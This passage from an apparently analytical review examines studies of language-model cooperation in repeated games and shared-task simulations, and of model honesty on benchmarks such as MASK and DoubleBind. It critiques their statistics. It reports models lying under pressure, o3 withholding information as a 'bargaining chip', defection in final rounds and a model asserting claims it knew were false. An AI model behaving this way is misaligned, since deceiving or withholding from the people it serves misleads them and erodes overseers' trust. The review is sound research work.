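| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |

These figures allow a rough correction. If Haiku's partners had cooperated 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku had reacted to them in the same way, its rate would have been about

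$$0.72 \times 68.5 + 0.28 \times 5.1 \approx 51 \text{ per cent.}$$

The same calculation gives 68 per cent for Opus, so the gap shrinks to about 17 points. If both models had faced Haiku's partners instead, the gap would have been about 12 points. Partners may therefore account for roughly half of the difference between the tiers. The correction is approximate, because a partner such as tit-for-tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates more, so some of the difference in partners results from Opus's own behaviour.

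GPT-5.4, the larger model, cooperated much more than GPT-5 Mini. Different partners can't explain the gap, because GPT-5 Mini cooperated only about a tenth of the time even when its partner had just cooperated. The two models also come from different releases, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

The split between the two experiments also weakens Affonso's main conclusion, that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation. The table Affonso cites for this lists averages for each company but nothing on the other three factors. Some of the averages are also wrong. For example, the table gives 55.2 per cent for Anthropic, whose six models average 60.2. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance among the 25 models, and the experiment a model took part in accounts for 36 per cent. But sorting the models at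 random into seven groups, the number of developers, would account for 25 per cent on average, while sorting them into two, the number of experiments, would account for only 4. The experiment is therefore arguably the better predictor, though it reflects both the size of the models and the partners they met.

One reliable difference between developers is that Anthropic's models cooperated more than Google's or OpenAI's. All nine frontier models played against the same fixed strategies. Anthropic's four cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, Google's two 36 and 56 per cent, and OpenAI's three 23 to 54 per cent. Anthropic's models also responded to cooperation with cooperation more often than any of the others. Each model played only once against each strategy in each game, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

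### The last round and the single game

Average rates hide another difference, which appears in the last round, when a player has nothing more to gain from a partner's goodwill. These are the cooperation rates of some of Affonso's models in ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
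| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9, but in round 10, the last, Gemini stopped cooperating entirely while Opus cooperated as often as before. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. GPT-4.1 also stopped, and it has no reasoning training, so a model doesn't need such training to exploit the end of a game. Anthropic's models haven't always kept cooperating at the same rate, since Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation almost in half in the last round.

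Affonso interprets Opus's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but admits that the model may not be applying end-of-game logic to these choices. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because Opus almost always answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A player who did that without thinking about the end of the game would produce the same results. Under either explanation, a partner gets the same treatment as long as Opus keeps responding this way.

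End-of-game behaviour may depend on the setting too. In de Melo and colleagues' game, Gemini 3 never defected in the last round if its partner had been generous and had a good reputation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models look more consistent, since GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating at the end of that game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't. Perrault and Wilder's tests of newer models fit this contrast, because reputation affected GPT-5.6 Sol's generosity but hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1's.

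A single prisoner's dilemma is all last round, and there the differences between developers nearly vanish. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested eight recent models, among them Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them defected essentially every time, while the older GPT-4o switched between the two options. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cooperated almost every time in Li and Shirado's single games, so Haiku's defection suggests that unconditional cooperation isn't a fixed trait of the company's models. (Haiku is a small model, though, and each result rests on only ten samples.)

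The eight models again behaved differently from one another when the prompt included how similar their partner was to them. GPT-5.4 mini still defected at every level of similarity. Haiku's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, and fell to zero when similarity was 100 per cent. The other six went from full defection at 0 per cent similarity to full cooperation at 100 per cent. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players, so here too they cooperated because they judged it to be in their interest.

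### Strategies that evolve

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared model generations using a benchmark that Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model being tested writes complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain language. A model then turns these strategies into computer programs that play matches of 1,000 rounds.

Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A simulation then starts with twelve players, four of each attitude. Players who earn more are more likely to be copied, each copy replaces another player, and the process continues until only one attitude is left. If all three did equally well, each would take over in a third of the runs. Zúñiga Bolívar ran every simulation 500 times and repeated the exercise with three styles of prompt. One style, "Refine", had the model criticise and rewrite its strategies.

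The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar stated four hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models keep the cooperative bias of older ones | Confirmed | Cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt |
| Better reasoning makes aggressive strategies more effective | Partly supported | Rewriting raised their relative earnings in all four models, but other prompts showed no systematic gain |
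| Developers differ substantially | Confirmed | Aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the others |
| Newer models cope better with accidental moves | Suggestive only | Random errors cost Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 6 points of cooperative takeovers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, but the difference could be chance |

The first result is weak in four of the ten combinations, where cooperative strategies beat neutral ones by only one or two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A safer conclusion is that aggressive strategies won less than a third of the time, their even share, when the three attitudes started out equal and no moves were accidental. They took over in at most 27 per cent of those runs, though random errors raised this to as much as 40 per cent.

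There was little sign that cooperation declined from one generation to the next. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and 14 per cent for the older GPT-4o. When eight of the twelve players started aggressive, the newer models again did better with the standard prompt. After rewriting, aggressive strategies took over more often with the newer Claude model than with the older one (59 per cent against 50 per cent), but less often with the newer OpenAI model (28 per cent against 49 per cent).

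However, this benchmark doesn't measure how cooperative a model is when left to itself. The prompt tells the model which attitude to adopt, and the simulation shows which of its strategies earn the most. The measure of this is the ratio of average earnings,

$$\mathrm{ICD} = \frac{\bar u(\text{aggressive})}{\bar u(\text{cooperative})},$$

where ICD stands for "index of differential capabilities". GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest ratio, 0.454, because its aggressive strategies almost never cooperated. Its other strategies responded by defecting, which left the aggressors with about 1 point a round, while cooperative players earned 3 with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 41 per cent of the time even with one another, earned more, and took over more often. A model can therefore score as more "cooperative" on this test because it writes more ruthless aggressors.

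The evidence for the third hypothesis is also weaker than its verdict implies. With the standard prompt, three of the six pairs of models differed significantly in how often aggressive strategies took over. All three pairs included Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of them paired it with another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from three different companies, didn't differ significantly from one another. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges the gap between the two Google models and warns against treating the developer as the cause.

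Also, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences in programming could look like differences in strategy. To avoid this, a follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of four Chinese models. Aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, the lowest rate, and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest. Four of the six pairs of models differed significantly, so companies in the same country can differ even when the translator is the same. But cooperative strategies came first in 6 of 12 combinations with GPT-5.4 Mini as translator and in 9 of 12 with another. The follow-up gives 9 of 12 for Western models, so changing the translator changed the count by as much as the gap between Chinese and Western models.

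Cooperation also depends on how strategies are selected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in three group dilemmas, in simulations where users copy whichever strategies earn their peers the most. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and left everyone worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. GPT-5.4 Mini did best of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, where twelve players met in pairs, so a good result in that setting doesn't guarantee one in large groups.

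### When helping costs nothing

All these games give players some reason not to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model work in an imaginary company for 20 rounds, and each agent always has two tasks. A task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents can ask for information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending information carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent who submits a task gets its revenue, but every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

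The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others request and submit every finished task. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the information and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about

$$10 \times 2 \times \frac{20}{2} = 200$$

tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of that, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

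An agent can do badly because it doesn't help others or because it manages its own work poorly. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent out every useful request, and the agents decided only whether to reply and when to submit. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks finished, as a percentage of the 204:

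| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When replies were automated, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini finished over 90 per cent of the possible tasks, so they were able to ask for information and submit tasks. When requests were automated instead, they finished fewer than 20 per cent. Yadav and colleagues concluded that all three models withhold information or delay sending it.

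But withholding doesn't explain why o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did much worse with automated requests than with no help. If they ignored the same share of requests either way, they should have finished at least as many tasks when the system made every request for them. Something about the automated version must have changed how these two models behaved.

When the system sent the requests, GPT-5-mini answered 65 per cent of those it received, up from 45, but finished half as many tasks. o3-mini answered 77 per cent, down from 95. Both models also submitted a smaller share of the tasks they had completed. o3-mini's submission rate fell from 95 to 61 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's from 95 to 71. An agent receives a new task only when it submits an old one, so each unsubmitted task also blocks later work.

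The agents may have spent their turns dealing with incoming requests and neglected their own tasks. They may also have assumed that the system sending their requests would submit their work too. Yadav and colleagues didn't test either explanation. If submission were automated as well as requests, any remaining shortfall would have to come from the replies.

The private notes that agents wrote before acting support the claim that o3 withheld information, but not that o3-mini did. About 39 per cent of o3's notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 0.1 per cent for o3-mini. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". These percentages come from searching for set phrases, which could miss a model that withholds information without saying so.

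Yadav and colleagues also tried two remedies. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, while spelling out the best policy raised it by 83 per cent. This is consistent with o3 having withheld pieces because it gained nothing by sending them. The instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output and the bonus raised it by 75 per cent, so that model may have needed clearer directions more than an incentive.

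The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less rests mainly on the contrast between o3 and o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between tasks finished and capability, as measured by users' votes on the Chatbot Arena website, was 0.16. Yadav and colleagues say that capability fails to predict cooperation. But with so few models, the true correlation could be almost anything. The usual way to get a margin of error is to transform the correlation $r$ into

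$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \approx 0.16,$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or about 0.45 for eight models. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ therefore runs from −0.72 to 1.04. Converted back, it gives a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. The data are compatible with capable models being much less cooperative, much more cooperative or neither. The number of finished tasks also reflects how well agents manage their own work, so it isn't a pure measure of cooperation to begin with.

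Scores differ more clearly by developer than by capability. When requests were automated, OpenAI's four models had the four lowest scores, between 15 and 30 per cent, while the models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all scored above 70. If the eight scores were unrelated to developer, the chance of OpenAI's models taking all four bottom places would be 1 in 70. One of those four, GPT-4.1-mini, is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's models might be less willing to help, or they might share a difficulty with the automated version of the task.

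## Truthfulness and honesty as models grow

Honesty depends partly on what a model believes, whereas a model's moves are enough to show whether it cooperates. TruthfulQA, one of the best-known tests in this area, doesn't measure belief.

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021. It asks questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (the popular answer, arthritis, is a myth). Larger models generally did worse on it because they repeated human misconceptions more often. By 2024 the trend had reversed. *Safetywashing* reported a correlation of +81.2 per cent between chat models' TruthfulQA scores and their capability, almost the same as for the ETHICS test of moral knowledge.

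Neither trend provides much evidence about honesty. A model that has absorbed the arthritis myth and repeats it is honest but inaccurate, and one that has learned that the myth is false scores higher because it knows more. Models also have no particular reason to lie on these questions, so a model that would readily lie for an employer could still answer them all correctly.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

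*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Safetywashing*, measures truthfulness and honesty separately. It contains 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to lie. The researchers published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers had overfitted to the public ones.

Each situation involves a simple claim whose truth is known. One of these claims is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, which is true, since it was 11.4 per cent. The test has three steps. (The pressure prompt and the model's replies in this example are invented.)

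1. Find out what the model believes. The researchers ask three times, neutrally, whether the rate was above 5 per cent, and then ask two related questions, such as roughly how many Americans were poor that year. If the answers are consistent, they count as a belief. Suppose the model consistently answers that the rate was above 5 per cent.
2. Apply pressure. A separate prompt makes the model a speechwriter for a politician who boasts that poverty has almost vanished, and asks for a paragraph on 2020. Suppose the model writes that fewer than one American in twenty was poor.
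3. Compare the two. A second language model, the judge, works out which version of the claim each reply supports. Here the statement contradicts the belief, so it counts as a lie.

Accuracy comes from comparing the belief with the truth, which gives four combinations:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
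| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row the model tells the truth by accident, and MASK still counts it as lying.

Two more outcomes are possible. The model may be evasive under pressure, or its answers to the neutral questions may be too inconsistent to count as a belief. Neither counts as a lie, so the honesty score is

$$H = 1 - P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{honest answer}) + P(\text{evasion}) + P(\text{no belief}).$$

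Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict 86.4 per cent of the time. They also removed the pressure after GPT-4o had replied and asked it whether it had lied. Its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases, so the test seems to detect statements that the model treats as false.

However, MASK checks only one claim per reply, so it undercounts deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a reply about rodents at a church in which the model invented a pest-control effort but didn't lie about the claim being tested, which was whether the staff knew. The paper says the undercount matters less for comparing models, which is reasonable as long as it is similar for all of them.

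### Larger models lied more

Across 27 models from five families, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Training compute had a correlation of +87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with the honesty score.

Pooling families can create a false trend, so it is worth looking within each one. These are the published lie rates for four families of open models:

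| Family | Lies, smallest model to largest (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B 21.5, 13B 24.7, 70B 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B 23.5, 70B 43.5, 405B 28.0 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7B 35.1, 32B 42.5, 72B 47.8, 110B 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 15.4, 1.5B 26.9, 3B 33.8, 7B 39.0, 14B 47.7, 32B 43.9, 72B 49.2 |

Lying also mostly increases with size within model families, so differences between developers can't explain the whole trend. The largest Llama 3.1 and Qwen1.5 models are exceptions. But Llama 3.1 405B also gave fewer honest answers than the 70B model (21.6 per cent against 27.1), so it lied less only because it more often evaded the question or had no clear belief.

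The same scoring rule makes small models look more honest than they are. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1 per cent of cases, which gave it an honesty score of 86.9, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4. But it gave an honest answer in only 13.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for Claude. In the other 73 per cent, Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief. A model can lie only about things it has a belief about, so larger models, which have more beliefs, can lie in more cases.

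A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested counting only honest answers and lies. On that measure Qwen2.5 still gets worse with size. Lies make up 49 per cent of what is left for the 0.5B model and 68 per cent for the 72B model. I would not read the whole rise as growing dishonesty, though,

 because on a yes-or-no claim, a model whose statements had nothing to do with its beliefs would contradict them about half the time. The smallest model's even split may be closer to guessing than to honesty.

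Ren and colleagues made a similar correction. When they left out the cases without a belief but kept the evasions, the negative correlation with compute weakened but did not disappear. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on that prompt if it lied in any of the runs. This raised the lie rate of the smallest Qwen2.5 model from 15.4 to 41.1 per cent, while the largest model's rate rose less, from 49.2 to 61.9 per cent. When they made both changes, no correlation remained. There is therefore fairly good evidence that larger models lied more on a single attempt, but only weak evidence that they can more often be made to lie at all.

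Two reasoning models lied less than their non-reasoning counterparts, which suggests that greater capability doesn't always make models lie more. DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9 per cent of cases, compared with 53.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Honest answers accounted for 3.9 points of that 10.6-point difference, and the rest came from more cases of evasion or no belief. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lied much less than Qwen2.5-32B (25.2 per cent against 43.9), but it also gave fewer honest answers (20.3 per cent against 28.7).

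### Which later scores are comparable

Several groups have since published MASK scores, but they don't all use the same questions or scoring. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses the 500 private questions and the original honesty score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public questions and the same kind of score, the share of prompts on which the model did not contradict its own belief.

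Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives two scores for each model. One is the original honesty score, and the other, "normalized" score leaves out cases where the model has no clear belief. The report's text compares 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with about 45 per cent for Meta's own Code World Model (CWM), which specialises in programming. The 45 is a normalized score, but the 88.3 matches neither of the figures in Meta's table. The table gives 87.3 against 44.8 on the normalized score, and 88.7 against 52.6 on the original one. The gap is large either way. (CWM's figures are for its final answers alone, without its visible reasoning.)

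In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the public questions on twelve models themselves. They describe their score as the share of prompts that a model answers truthfully. Taken literally, that would leave out evasions, so it is safest to compare their scores only with one another.

xAI's scores don't belong in the same table. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on a modified version of MASK, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version called "MASK-Rectified".

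Two testers can follow the same rules and still get different scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 in the original paper and 72.3 on Scale's leaderboard, but Llama 3.1 405B scored 72.0 in the paper and only 61.4 on the leaderboard. A difference of a few points between testers therefore means little, and the 405B model's apparent improvement over the 70B version may be partly due to how they were measured.

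### Scores of newer models

The table uses the original honesty score, though this is uncertain for Ahn and colleagues' figures. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) is the source for Anthropic's own results.

| Model | Honesty score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 95.3 | Scale Labs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 55.9 | Scale Labs |
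| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7 | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5 | Meta |
| CWM | 52.6 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0 | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4 | Mashable |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3 | Mashable |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4 | Mashable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | Mashable |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58 | Ahn and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 48 | Ahn and colleagues |

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 93.5 per cent, within the margin of error of Scale's figure. Scale's questions are private, so Sonnet 4 can't have got its score on them by memorising the public ones.

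Developers publish too little about training compute for anyone to recalculate the 2025 correlation for these models, but the strong negative trend probably no longer holds. Several Claude models, which are far more capable than anything in the original sample, score above 90. Ahn and colleagues also found high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A strong positive trend doesn't fit either. Gemini 3 Flash scores about the same as Google's much older Gemini 2.0 Flash (49.1 on Scale's leaderboard), and Qwen3-Coder scores 37 points lower than gpt-oss-120b despite having four times as many parameters.

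Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, scores no better than CWM and Qwen3-Coder, so specialising in code isn't a good explanation for their low scores. The developer's choices seem to matter more. xAI, for example, has a language model judge the severity of bad behaviour such as deception during training, and lowers the reward accordingly. Such training can make a model more honest without making it more capable, and a developer that leaves it out may get a capable model that lies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI considered less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse.

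Researchers can also raise the honesty score without further training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shifted the internal state of Llama-3.3-70B in a direction associated with honesty while the model wrote its answers, which raised its score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The model already had the knowledge it needed to answer honestly, so its low score reflected how it tended to answer.

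Ren and colleagues found some evidence that that propensity reflects a model's preferences. They had models choose between outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes lied less on MASK (a correlation of −51.9 per cent).

### When a more capable model scores worse

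Honesty can still fall from one release to the next, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1. It was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, yet it scored lower on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts that steer the model towards false claims, for instance that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the model identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm, then complied.

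It's debatable whether this is lying. Someone who asks for an essay arguing that aliens built the pyramids isn't deceived by getting one, although later readers might be. Ren and colleagues wrote their situations so that the output could plausibly mislead somebody, but they did not check each reply for an intention to mislead. According to Scale Labs, about half of the prompts in the disinformation category directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't believe. A model that gets better at following instructions could therefore score worse on MASK without becoming less candid with its users. This might explain part of the 2025 trend, since larger models are usually better at playing the role a prompt assigns.

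Other results for Mythos 5.1 support that distinction. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in Anthropic's automated audit, where one model probes another in thousands of simulated scenarios. It was less sycophantic and less likely to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. So in this release, honesty under pressure fell, honesty without pressure rose somewhat, and overall factual accuracy stayed about the same.

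A model's MASK score also doesn't predict how well it deceives when a game requires it. Ahn and colleagues had models play Among Us, in which hidden "imposters" try to eliminate the other players without being caught. The correlation between a model's MASK score and its win rate as an imposter was −0.16, which with twelve models is indistinguishable from zero. This isn't surprising, because winning as an imposter takes skill at deception, while MASK measures willingness to deceive.

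### Reasoning and truthfulness in base models

A more ambitious account of TruthfulQA's reversal comes from Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, who compared 63 base models from 16 families. Amin measured reasoning with HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. For each step up in size within a family, the "coupling" between them is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}}.$$

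Amin found that truthfulness scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose among small models, but that the two rose together among large models. The size at which the relationship changed varied from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. In the Pythia family, which has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989. Among Llama, Falcon and OPT models above 7 billion parameters, the correlation was above +0.78.

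The crossover point is uncertain even in Pythia, which Amin calls the best-characterised family. The estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The upper end is larger than any Pythia model, so the data are consistent with Pythia never crossing over. The correlation of −0.989 also includes the two Pythia models above 3.5 billion parameters, so truthfulness is unlikely to have recovered much in them.

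Amin offers the OLMo family as independent confirmation. Between its 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag scores rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA scores stayed at 31.1 per cent, so the coupling was zero. But Amin used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula for where the crossover should fall, so they can't be an independent test of that formula.

The claim that the positive relation continues in frontier models has a bigger problem, which is that the evidence for it doesn't measure truthfulness. Amin reports a correlation of +0.72 across 34 models from ten developers between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This shows that models good at one difficult task tend to be good at another.

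HellaSwag is also a weak measure of reasoning. It tests how well a model recognises the likely continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA's wrong answers are things that people often say. A small model that gets better at predicting ordinary text could therefore improve on HellaSwag and get worse on TruthfulQA. This explanation doesn't require a conflict between reasoning and truth, and it doesn't involve lying.

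Amin argues that the conflict in small models comes from a bottleneck at the output, where a narrow model can't express both abilities at once. (A model's width is the number of values in its internal state at each position in the text.) As evidence, Amin divided both scores by the model's width, and the correlation turned positive in all five families tested. In Pythia it went from −0.989 to +0.963. Amin concedes that dividing two scores by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation. Four invented models show how strong this effect can be:

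| Relative width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag ÷ width | TruthfulQA ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 23 | 12.5 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 22 | 7.5 | 2.75 |

The original scores have a correlation of exactly −1. After the division, the correlation is +0.99, because both columns now mostly reflect the width. We would therefore expect Amin's positive correlations even if there were no bottleneck.

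Amin's other evidence for the bottleneck is that a wider output layer increased the coupling inside the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 0.639 to 0.805. Amin uses "coupling" differently here, to mean the similarity between the model's internal states on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. A higher value doesn't show that the model would answer more questions truthfully.

Amin's more useful finding may be that two model families, Phi and Qwen3, showed no negative phase at any size tested. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data, but acknowledges that other parts of the training recipe also changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If the explanation is right, small models can improve without becoming less truthful, even on a test that rewards knowledge more than honesty.

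## Honesty after deliberation and reasoning training

MASK measures how often models lie under pressure, but it doesn't test whether they would lie less if they reasoned first. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) compared models' immediate answers to moral dilemmas with their answers after reasoning. Reasoning made the models more honest, whereas it had made Li and Shirado's models less cooperative. Training models to reason, as opposed to having them reason before answering, seems to make them less willing to admit that they don't know something.

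### Dilemmas that put a price on honesty

Each dilemma in Yuan and colleagues' DoubleBind collection has a deceptive option and an honest option that involves some loss. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. Giving the teammate credit means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, depending on the version. The researchers also added such losses to an older collection, DailyDilemmas. In one of its dilemmas, a competitive gamer finds a bug that guarantees victory, and reporting it would mean losing the match and its prize money.

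Yuan and colleagues measured a model's immediate answer by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B right after the dilemma. To get a considered answer, they told the model to deliberate first, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length, and then measured the same probabilities. They tested instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen3, and Olmo 3 7B, none with special training in reasoning.

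The immediate answers favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made the honest option more likely in all three model families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, also became more honest when it reasoned, but its thinking level (low, medium or high) made almost no difference. The study also covers versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 trained for reasoning, but it again compares the same model's answers with and without thinking, so it can't show how the training affected honesty.

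Some of the effect may come from the request to reason rather than the reasoning itself. Yuan and colleagues found that the request alone often changed a model's answer to the honest one, before the model wrote anything. A model told to deliberate about a moral dilemma may infer that the tempting answer is wrong. The order of the options also mattered, because models tended to choose whichever came last. Reasoning weakened this tendency, and it raised honesty most when the deceptive option was last. But honesty rose in nearly every condition with either order, so order can't explain the whole effect.

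A more serious limit is that the models only recommend actions and don't perform them. Yuan and colleagues chose this design to keep the experiment controlled, and acknowledge that it doesn't capture what a model would do under stress. The raise at stake isn't the model's own, either. A model could advise a person to admit a mistake and still hide its own.

Lying can also be kinder than telling the truth. In one dilemma, a babysitter has fed chicken to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. The sitter can say the child did, which counts as honest, or claim to have eaten it. Gemma 3 27B recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child from the parents' anger and partly to keep a job that paid $300 an hour.

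### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues think that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's internal states than deceptive ones. On this account, a model moves among those states as it reasons and tends to settle where answers are stable. The researchers rephrased the dilemmas, had the models reason again from scratch, and added random noise to the internal states during reasoning. Each of these changes flipped deceptive answers to honest ones more often than the reverse.

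Unequal flip rates are weak evidence by themselves, because most answers were honest to begin with. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of picking the honest option, whatever the dilemma. Out of 100 first answers, 20 are deceptive, and 16 of those become honest on a second try. Of the 80 honest answers, 16 become deceptive. The flip rate is 80 per cent for deceptive answers and 20 per cent for honest ones, but the total number of honest answers is still 80.

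The researchers also tested the internal states more directly. They took the states at the end of two reasoning traces that led to the same answer, moved in small steps from one to the other, and checked whether the model still favoured that answer along the way. In Olmo 3 7B, it did so on every path between honest answers but on only half the paths between deceptive ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 100 and 84 per cent. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models favoured the same answer along every path, honest or deceptive, until the researchers added noise. Honest answers therefore seem more stable than deceptive ones in some models, but this may not explain why reasoning makes all of them more honest.

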